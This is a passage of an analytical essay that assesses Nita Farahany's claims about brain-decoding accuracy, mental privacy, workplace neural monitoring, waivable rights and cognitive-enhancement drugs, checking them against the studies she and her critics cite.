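The editors' note contains a mistake of its own. The editors write that the decoder did better on word error rate than on BERTScore, and much worse on the other measures. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the length of the original, so a higher rate is worse. In his notes on the study's 2022 preprint, the researcher Andy Matuschak gives a rate of 0.92 to 0.94, or more than nine errors for every ten words. The editors probably read this as 92% accuracy or better. Matuschak adds that the measure is misleading here because it penalises a decoder that gets the meaning right in different words.

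Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *MapGuide*, tested how much better than chance the Tang decoder performed by rerunning it on recordings from three people and comparing its output with 200 randomly generated texts.

| Measure | What it compares | Better score | Tang decoder's lead over random text, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | Errors per word of the original | Lower | 7.7 to 13.0 |
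| BLEU | Words in the output that also occur in the original | Higher | 4.8 to 7.6 |
| METEOR | Matching words, as a share of both texts | Higher | 5.7 to 10.5 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of meaning | Higher | 7.8 to 15.2 |

Chance doesn't produce leads like these, so the decoder was detecting something real. But standard deviations measure how certain an advantage is, and a certain advantage can still be small. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time over a million tosses, the result is 20 standard deviations from what a fair coin would average. Zhao and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, called the decoder's improvement over random performance "marginal".

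The language model also complicates the comparison, since it can write plausible stories without brain data. *BrainLLM* (2023), a paper on another decoder, reports that the Tang system still beat a null model on BLEU and METEOR when given shuffled brain recordings. Some of the lead over chance may therefore not depend on the listener's brain activity at that moment.

The university's summary is easier to defend than Farahany's. According to UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023), the output closely matched the intended meaning about half the time. When a participant heard a speaker say they didn't have their driver's licence yet, the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet". The researchers picked such examples by hand. The result is still impressive, because earlier non-invasive decoders had typically managed only single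 words or short sentences. But most listeners would take "80%-plus" to mean that four in five words or thoughts came out right, and nothing in the study supports that.

### Consent, resistance and the bank PIN

The Tang decoder needed about 16 hours of recordings from each person. Huth told UT Austin that a participant had to spend those hours lying "perfectly still, and paying good attention" to stories. When the researchers tried a trained decoder on someone else, the output was unintelligible.

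The researchers also asked trained participants to resist the decoder. Doctrow reports in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, a summary for the US National Institutes of Health, that the decoder could no longer reproduce a recorded story when participants named and imagined animals, or told themselves a different story, as they listened.

This is good evidence against secret mind reading with fMRI, but the test showed only that people can hide what they are hearing by thinking about something else. Somebody under interrogation would instead want to hide what they are thinking. They would need to know they were being scanned and keep up the distraction throughout. Tang told Physics World that "this could all change as technology gets better" and called for policies to protect mental privacy.

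Decoders can already work with less training data from each new person. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* describes earlier studies that trained a decoder on one person's brain responses to stories, then transferred it to another person by matching how both people's brains responded to silent films. The second person still has to lie in a scanner and watch the films, but doesn't need to sit through all the stories.

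Farahany's best-known example of brain reading without consent is the extraction of a bank PIN. She mentioned it at Davos and explained it more fully in The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*. Researchers embedded prompts in a video game that people played while wearing a neural headset. The players didn't consciously notice the prompts, but their brains' reactions helped the researchers work out the players' PINs and addresses.

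In this kind of attack, the software shows a person candidate numbers and looks for the brain's automatic response to a familiar one. It can only test the numbers it shows, so it can't extract whatever number the person happens to be thinking about. In *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey of the field, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) likewise warn against treating the identification of a candidate as transcription.

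Farahany gave The Record no success rate, so the example is hard to assess. Suppose the headset doubled an attacker's chance of guessing each digit, from one in ten to one in five. The chance of guessing all four on the first try would rise from one in 10,000 to one in 625. The attack would still rarely work against a particular customer, but across a million customers it would guess about 1,600 PINs instead of 100. The example does show that agreeing to wear a headset for a game is different from agreeing to everything the headset could reveal. Farahany's argument for limiting the purposes of collection depends more on that difference than on how well a headset can detect a PIN.

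### Decoding in 2025 and 2026

Better algorithms have since extracted more information from the same kinds of signal. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) pooled EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from 723 people who read or listened to sentences in three languages. MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields with a large laboratory machine. On the best datasets, a simple linear decoder choosing from 250 words ranked the correct one in its top ten about 6% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing. Their deep-learning system did so up to 37% of the time.

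On a harder test, with 50 possible words and only the first guess counting, the system was right 20% of the time. Chance would give 2%, and an earlier study with a brain implant had reached 39.5%. The comparison makes the newer system look somewhat better than it is, because its participants perceived words the experimenters had chosen, while a person who has lost their speech has to produce words. Many of the decoded sentences were also poor. For example, the system decoded "Sherlock Holmes sat up with a whistle" as "Sherlock Holmes stretched up on the wall".

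These results count partly against the pessimism of Farahany's 2019 paper, since better software made a large difference on the same recordings, but they also support some of it. On one dataset, averaging just eight predictions for the same word raised top-ten accuracy to nearly 80%, so noise was still limiting the system, and a decoder of private thoughts would not have eight recordings of the same thought to average. MEG also gave clearly better results than EEG, the technology that fits in an earbud.

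Silent speech is even harder to decode. *The current status of foundation models in decoding inner speech* (Sümer-Arpak, Saini and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to do it without surgery. One EEG system tried to identify which of six words or categories a person was silently saying and was right 16.5% of the time, about as often as random guessing would be. Another EEG system reached 39.6% on individual words, but also from a fixed list.

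The review also covers a system that used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), a more portable way of measuring blood flow in the brain. Farahany had told 80,000 Hours that, based on synthetic data, the Texas approach seemed to work with fNIRS at high accuracy. The newer fNIRS system, tested on the silent speech of four people, got a BERTScore of 0.88, higher than the score Farahany had called mind reading, but its word error rate was 0.84. Sümer-Arpak and colleagues judged such performance too low for reliable communication.

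Researchers now check more carefully where decoded sentences come from. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026) says that standard text scores can't show whether a sentence came from the brain or from patterns the language model has learned, so it includes a test with noise. Any claim about a commercial mind-reading product should have to pass the same test.

Brain implants are well ahead of noninvasive devices. Yang and colleagues describe systems that let people with paralysis produce whole sentences of text, or continuous synthetic speech, by attempting to speak. They also describe newer implant research on inner speech, where the person imagines the words without trying to say them. That is much closer to reading a thought, but it requires brain surgery and a patient who wants to be understood, so it is weak evidence of what an employer could learn from earbuds.

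Some of the sceptics' evidence could soon be out of date. *How Many Bytes Can You Take* (2024) estimated the ideal performance of an fMRI decoder and concluded that a practical one is "likely possible given further algorithmic improvements". Even with such a decoder, a scanner would still be hard to hide.

### Greely and the charge of jumping the gun

Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who has known Farahany for about two decades, put the sceptical case to her in person after her talk at Stanford, and the law school published the exchange. Greely described himself as the anchor slowing her down. He said people have always read each other's minds from faces and body language, and they do it badly. In studies of mock juries, people spot lies about 54% of the time. A few participants at first scored around 80%, but when researchers retested them six months later, their first scores didn't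 predict their second at all. Their high scores had been luck, and very high accuracy in a small decoding study might be luck too.

Greely said of the technology, "I still think it is not there", and thought Farahany would agree. But she had persuaded him that more was coming than he had expected. He compared her to the reporters who kept writing that the baseball player Reggie Jackson was about to retire, which Jackson denied while telling them to keep writing it because they would eventually be right. Greely now worries that Farahany will be right sooner than he would like, and he supports work on standards and model laws.

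He also said he couldn't yet see the "killer app" that would get everyone wearing brain sensors. Farahany replied that it already exists, and that it is generative AI. Chatbots can already build a picture of users' minds from conversation, so we can ask whether cognitive liberty needs protection without waiting for neurotechnology. This is a good answer to the charge that her concern is premature, but it also makes brain sensors much less important to her case. A reader who became interested because of the headsets might reasonably feel that the subject has changed.

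Farahany told the Stanford audience that the Texas study had found language represented redundantly across the brain, so a wearable might need to cover only one region. She admitted that this was "a little unclear". Redundancy would reduce the area a wearable has to cover, but it wouldn't remove the noise that an EEG sensor picks up through the skull.

In an interview, the Guardian suggested to Farahany that her concerns might be premature. She answered that nobody can literally read complex thoughts yet, that devices can already read some brain activity, and that rules should come before mass use. The evidence supports the first two points. The third is sensible because companies are easier to regulate before their income depends on the data, but lawmakers can also write early rules for abilities that the devices don't have. Farahany makes much the same complaint about the American laws.

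Farahany's argument from the speed of progress is weaker. She told The Record that whenever somebody says a capability is five or ten years away, a leap in AI makes them take it back within months. That has happened often enough in AI, but the same reasoning would justify almost any prediction. She also told 80,000 Hours that she wouldn't be surprised if, within a few years or less, employers could move from reading broad emotional states to decoding more complex thought. The EEG results of 2026 are still far from that.

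### When the reading is wrong

An inaccurate brain decoder can also harm people. Farahany told 80,000 Hours that after her Davos talk, a chief executive told her his company had tried brain monitoring on more than 1,000 employees and used the results in hiring and firing decisions. If the readings were mostly noise, some of those people lost out because of irrelevant signals such as blinks. Giattino and colleagues cite a report from China that employers reassigned workers or sent them home when sensors in their hats detected "emotional spikes".

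Courts have also faced overstated claims about brain decoding. Indian investigators used an EEG test that supposedly showed whether a suspect had committed a crime. Giattino and colleagues called this "simply not possible given current capabilities". India's Supreme Court overturned one conviction that had involved the test, but did not bar defendants from taking it voluntarily. Farahany says that police in the United Arab Emirates have apparently obtained murder convictions by looking for signs of recognition in suspects' brain activity.

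The danger is worse if people trust brain readings too much. Experiments have found that people sometimes defer to a machine just after watching it fail. The evidence on brain data in particular is mixed. In one study with fictional defendants, EEG evidence influenced people's judgements, but the overall strength of the case mattered more.

So the sceptics can't conclude from poor accuracy that workers and suspects have nothing to fear. But these cases may not call for a right to mental privacy. An employer who misreads a worker's brain hasn't learned anything true about the worker's mind. The worker's complaint is unfair treatment based on bad evidence, which employment law or the rules of evidence could address by requiring proof that the device works. Farahany's framework adds more when the monitoring itself puts pressure on people. She told the Stanford audience about Chinese fifth-graders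 who had to wear headsets that reported their attention to teachers, parents and the state, and asked her listeners to "set aside for a moment if it even showed any real data" and imagine being the child.

Accuracy standards would also stop helping once a device met them. A headset that correctly reported every wandering thought would satisfy a court's demand for reliable evidence but leave the worker with less privacy than an inaccurate one. When the interviewer suggested that her concern was unreliable data, Farahany replied, "I worry about it for far more than accuracy."

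## The objection that the rights can be outweighed or waived

If a brain sensor did work, an employer could use it to learn when a worker was tired, bored or afraid. Farahany wants a right that would limit this power, but critics doubt that the one she proposes is strong enough. She treats mental privacy as a relative right, so a government or employer with a good enough reason can override it. People can also waive it, so a worker who needs the job may sign it away.

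Farahany openly acknowledges the first weakness, that rights can be outweighed. On the day her book came out, she told Wendell Wallach of the Carnegie Council, a nonprofit concerned with ethics in international affairs, that human rights are "rarely absolute" and that there are always exceptions for the military and national security. She treated only freedom of thought as absolute. Her other statements leave unclear whether individual self-determination can be outweighed, but here she said that it "gives way to strong-enough societal interest".

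### The workplace test

In her 2023 review of Farahany's book in The New York Review of Books, Sue Halpern quoted its rule for workplaces. The right to mental privacy would prohibit "unauthorized access" to employees' neural data unless an explicit law justified it. The law would have to serve a compelling societal interest and be narrow enough to balance that interest against the employee's. Even then, the employer could collect data only for the specific purpose and could not mine it for other insights about the employee.

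Monitoring lorry drivers for fatigue passes most of this test because preventing crashes is a compelling interest. A legislature would still have to pass a law, since a company's safety policy doesn't count as one.

The requirement of narrowness is harder to apply. Farahany told 80,000 Hours that SmartCap's system scores alertness from 1 to 5 and that the driver and the manager can see the score. A judge would have to decide whether the manager needs to see it when an alarm in the cab could wake the driver. If a camera that detects closing eyes worked as well, the judge might not allow brain sensors at all. A company might also want to use a month of scores to decide which drivers to dismiss. The wording of the test would support either the company's claim that this is for road safety or the drivers' claim that it is a second purpose.

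Farahany's example of a pay negotiation is much clearer. An employer calls a worker who is wearing company earbuds and offers a 2% raise. The worker is thrilled but hides it and says they were hoping for 10%. The earbuds record joy at the offer and fear during the request. The employer could easily afford 10%, but after looking at the data, says the next day that 2% is the limit. Farahany wrote this scenario for libertarians who trust the market to set working conditions. She wanted to show them that bargaining isn't free when one side can see the other's feelings.

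Even if the earbuds could tell joy from a blink, this use of them would fail the test, because no law authorises it and it serves only the employer's interest. If the employer had collected the data for safety, using it in a negotiation would also break the rule that data may be used only for its original purpose. Enforcement would be difficult because the worker in the story is relieved to get the 2% and has no reason to suspect anything.

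Many real cases would fall between these two. A wandering mind is dangerous in an air traffic controller and only costs money in an accountant, and many jobs are somewhere in the middle. Police interrogation is even less settled. Farahany asked on 80,000 Hours whether a bomb that was about to go off would justify interrogating a suspect's brain, but she didn't answer.

Halpern thinks the right balance will be hard to find because brain data is worth so much money, and notes that Congress has so far favoured big technology companies over privacy. Under the test, an employer's profit is not a sufficient reason, because the interest must be society's. But legislators would write the law authorising the monitoring, and companies can lobby them to describe a commercial interest as a public one.

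### The case for an absolute right

Some scholars want protection that no legislature could override. In *The Autonomous Mind*, Simon McCarthy-Jones (2019) argues that the absolute right to freedom of thought should include rights not to reveal one's thoughts, not to be penalised for them and not to have them manipulated. He reasons that people who lose freedom of thought also lose their dignity and their democracy.

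How far this differs from Farahany's position depends on what counts as a thought. Under her narrow definition, a worker's flash of disgust at a new company policy probably doesn't count. If the law did treat it as a thought, no employer could ever justify reading it.

Andrea Lavazza's *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* (2018) gives a reason for stronger protection even when the monitoring does no direct harm. Lavazza argues that people exercise autonomy in private as well as in public. Someone whose mind is open to inspection is less able to set their own rules of conduct, because they can't escape outside pressure while they think. This argument doesn't require an absolute right. A judge applying Farahany's test could accept it and count the monitoring itself as a burden on the driver, even if the company never misused the scores.

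Farahany treats mental privacy as a relative right because it covers so much. An absolute right to keep every mental state private would rule out fatigue alarms and might make it unlawful to notice that a colleague looks tired. European law already combines a narrow absolute right with a broader relative one. *Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation* explains that the European Convention on Human Rights treats the inner side of freedom of thought differently from its outward expression, which states may restrict.

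Her reason is convincing for fatigue but much less so for political opinions or a worker's feelings about joining a union. No public interest seems strong enough to let an employer read those. A law could keep mental privacy a relative right but ban a short list of uses outright. That would fit Farahany's view that probing staff for thoughts about unions shouldn't be an option, and it would give judges fewer chances to get the balance wrong.

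### Signing the right away

Another gap in the workplace test is that it prohibits "unauthorized" access, and an employee's signature looks a lot like authorisation. If a signature counts, an employer can avoid having to show a compelling interest by putting a consent form in the employment contract.

Halpern writes, "Rights do not protect us from ourselves if we are willing to waive them." She is responding to Farahany's prediction that people will have "reasons to want to share the brain data", just as they gave up their search histories for free browsers. Halpern calls this "a dubious calculus" and fears that people will give up control of their minds without meaning to.

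Farahany accepts that people may waive the right. "I'm fine with people making choices that are informed choices," she told 80,000 Hours, including giving up mental privacy for better advertisements. The interviewer didn't much mind who saw her reaction to a song, but Farahany warned her that brain data could also expose a white lie about a friend's couch, a prejudice that someone is trying to overcome, or a young person's sexual orientation before they are ready to tell anyone.

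Farahany's account of how brain sensors will spread makes informed choice look unlikely. One route is the brain password, which unlocks a phone by recognising a person's particular pattern of brain activity as they silently sing a song. She expects people to agree to this as casually as they agreed to face recognition, without realising how much else they are handing over. Nobody can be fully informed about what a better algorithm will extract from the same recording in ten years.

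People may waive their rights under pressure as well as out of ignorance. In the interview *When the Brain Becomes Data*, Eve Bowen quoted Halpern's line about waiving rights back to her and observed that people often feel they have no choice. Halpern agreed that the surveillance economy is very hard to escape, and said the ways out require "walling oneself off from the culture at large". The line in her review is therefore a little unfair, since many of the people it describes are not all that willing.

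Workers have even less choice than consumers. Farahany told the Carnegie Council that some American employers give staff brain-sensing headsets for stress relief and meditation as part of wellness programmes. The main US health privacy law doesn't cover data from these programmes, so employers can generally use it for whatever they want. Farahany confirmed, when Wallach asked, that they could sell it to a marketing company.

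The best defence Farahany described came from a union. Workers at an Australian mine objected to SmartCap, which monitors fatigue, because they felt a big corporation would be looking at their brains. Their union had the right to review new technology, and the mine needed its agreement to introduce any, so they kept the devices out. A miner refusing alone might have lost the job. Fatigue monitoring is the use that Farahany's test would most readily allow, so the miners' bargaining power protected them better than her version of mental privacy might have.

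### Incentives and data that stays on the device

Farahany discussed Halpern's review on 80,000 Hours but didn't mention the point about waiving rights, though she partly answered it elsewhere in the interview. She said that companies that depend on advertising will always want as much brain data as they can get, and that no liability scheme is enough to change their business models. In her view, the right therefore has to come with investment and other incentives that make it profitable to respect people's minds. In her best case, the data stays on the device, which then overwrites it. Her example was OpenBCI, a neurotechnology company that had asked her to be an adviser and wanted to keep data on the users' own devices.

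Farahany also wants to change the default on consent. She told Grimm that most companies selling neurotechnology have terms amounting to "The use of our product means that you agree to it", and that a right to mental privacy would forbid such terms. She added that the burden of protecting cognitive liberty can't fall on individuals.

These measures would deal with much of the consumer problem. People tend to keep default settings, so a company that has to ask for brain data will get less of it than one that collects it automatically. Storing data on the device, which Magee and colleagues also recommend, would leave companies with less data to misuse.

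They do less for employees. An employer negotiating pay doesn't earn anything from advertising, so new incentives for advertising companies wouldn't affect it. The employer doesn't need the raw recording either, because the earbuds could process everything on the device, delete the brain data and send the manager one word, "pleased". SmartCap's score from 1 to 5 is already a summary of this kind.

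A fuller answer would make part of the right impossible to waive. Employment law does this with the minimum wage, because many workers would have to accept less if the law allowed it. A similar rule could stop employers from requesting brain data beyond a fatigue warning, whatever the worker had signed. People could still share recordings with a doctor or researcher. Farahany has apparently not said whether she would accept such a rule. It would restrict informed choices, which she tolerates, but it fits her view that employers' power over employees makes workplace monitoring dangerous.

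### Smart drugs and the pressure to take them

Halpern's other main criticism is about the freedom to change one's own brain. Farahany's book applies this freedom to drugs and devices that improve focus or memory, and says "we ought to celebrate rather than prohibit them".

Halpern replies that the drugs mostly don't make healthy people think better. She cites a 2018 study of healthy students in which the stimulant Adderall didn't improve reading comprehension and impaired working memory. In another study, Adderall, Ritalin and modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, increased people's motivation but reduced the quality of their effort. Modafinil keeps people awake and attentive during boring tasks, but researchers at the University of Nottingham found that it seemed to help people with lower cognitive performance and impair those already at their best.

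The evidence for microdosing (taking barely perceptible amounts of a psychedelic) is no better. A 2019 study of 263 microdosers found that people expected large, wide-ranging benefits, while actual users reported limited ones.

Halpern's second argument is that freedom to take the drugs can make it harder to refuse them. She thinks students who see their classmates taking pills will worry about falling behind, and that removing the stigma of cheating would add to the pressure. Farahany rejects this in her book, citing a 2014 study of German students as evidence that people are "no more willing to take cognitive enhancers" when others do, though they are more likely to avoid them when others disapprove. Halpern quotes the same study as finding that use among peers did increase willingness.

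Halpern is right about the result. Sattler, Mehlkop and colleagues surveyed 2,877 students for *Evaluating the drivers of and obstacles to the willingness to use cognitive enhancement drugs* (2014). Each student read a description of a student considering a prescription drug to help her memorise material for an exam, then rated from 0 to 9 how willing they would be to take it in her position. The researchers varied eight details of the description, including how many of her friends used such drugs, how often people suggested them, and how strongly people around her would criticise their use.

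| Social detail | Change in average willingness |
|---|---|
| Half of friends use such drugs, compared with none | 29% higher |
| All friends use them, compared with none | 32% higher |
| Others suggest them very often, compared with never | No clear effect |
| Very strong criticism, compared with none | 29% lower |

Farahany's book is right about disapproval but wrong about peers. She may have confused friends' using the drugs with their suggesting them, which had no clear effect. *Impact of Contextual Factors and Substance Characteristics on Perspectives toward Cognitive Enhancement* (Sattler, Forlini and colleagues, 2013) had already found a similar effect of peers.

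The effect was small in absolute terms, though. Almost two-thirds of the students firmly refused the drug, and the average rating was only about 1 out of 9, so a 32% increase is roughly a third of a point. The question was also hypothetical, and the students might behave differently in practice. The study supports Halpern's claim that peer pressure exists, but it doesn't show that most students would give in to it.

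On 80,000 Hours, Farahany said that Halpern "really went after the science" and that this was "sort of beside the point". The book claimed that enhancement isn't cheating, and weak evidence that today's drugs work doesn't settle whether it would be wrong to use one that did.

This reply to the first argument is fair but incomplete. Halpern had conceded much of it in the review, comparing the freedom to take unproven drugs to the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet. But Farahany also says that a strong enough societal interest overrides self-determination. A government deciding whether to restrict a drug would have to weigh its benefits against its risks, including addiction, so how far the right extends depends partly on the science.

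Farahany's point about cheating is also weaker than it sounds. She accepts in her book that doping is cheating in sport because it breaks the rules of the game, but says life is different because nobody made up its rules. But a university exam does have such rules. Duke, Farahany's own university, changed its honour code in 2011 to treat unauthorised use of smart drugs as cheating. By her reasoning, a Duke student who takes them without authorisation is cheating. She can still argue that Duke should drop the rule, but then she needs to explain why it is bad.

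The "beside the point" reply doesn't address peer pressure, and may make the problem worse. A student who refuses drugs that don't work loses nothing except perhaps some confidence, but if the drugs do work, as Farahany asks us to suppose, that student will fall behind. In the German study, students were about a third more willing to take a drug that tripled what they could memorise than one that added 5%, so more of them would probably be willing to take a better drug.

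Farahany answered the second argument separately. She said she understood the worry about coercion but didn't think a ban was the solution, and that life isn't a zero-sum game in which one person's enhancement takes away another's opportunities. That is often true. If a drug helped a scientist find a cure, everyone would gain. But a law school has a fixed number of places, so an applicant who gets one with the help of a drug takes it from someone else. Farahany didn't suggest another way to protect people who would rather not take such drugs.

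A rule could protect refusal directly by forbidding schools and employers to require or reward enhancement. This wouldn't remove pressure from classmates, but it would stop institutions from adding to it. Such a rule would be hardest to apply in the armed forces. Wallach asked Farahany whether soldiers could truly consent to enhancement when they know that resisting their officers will count against them. Farahany said the concern was fair, and that there are always "military carve-outs".
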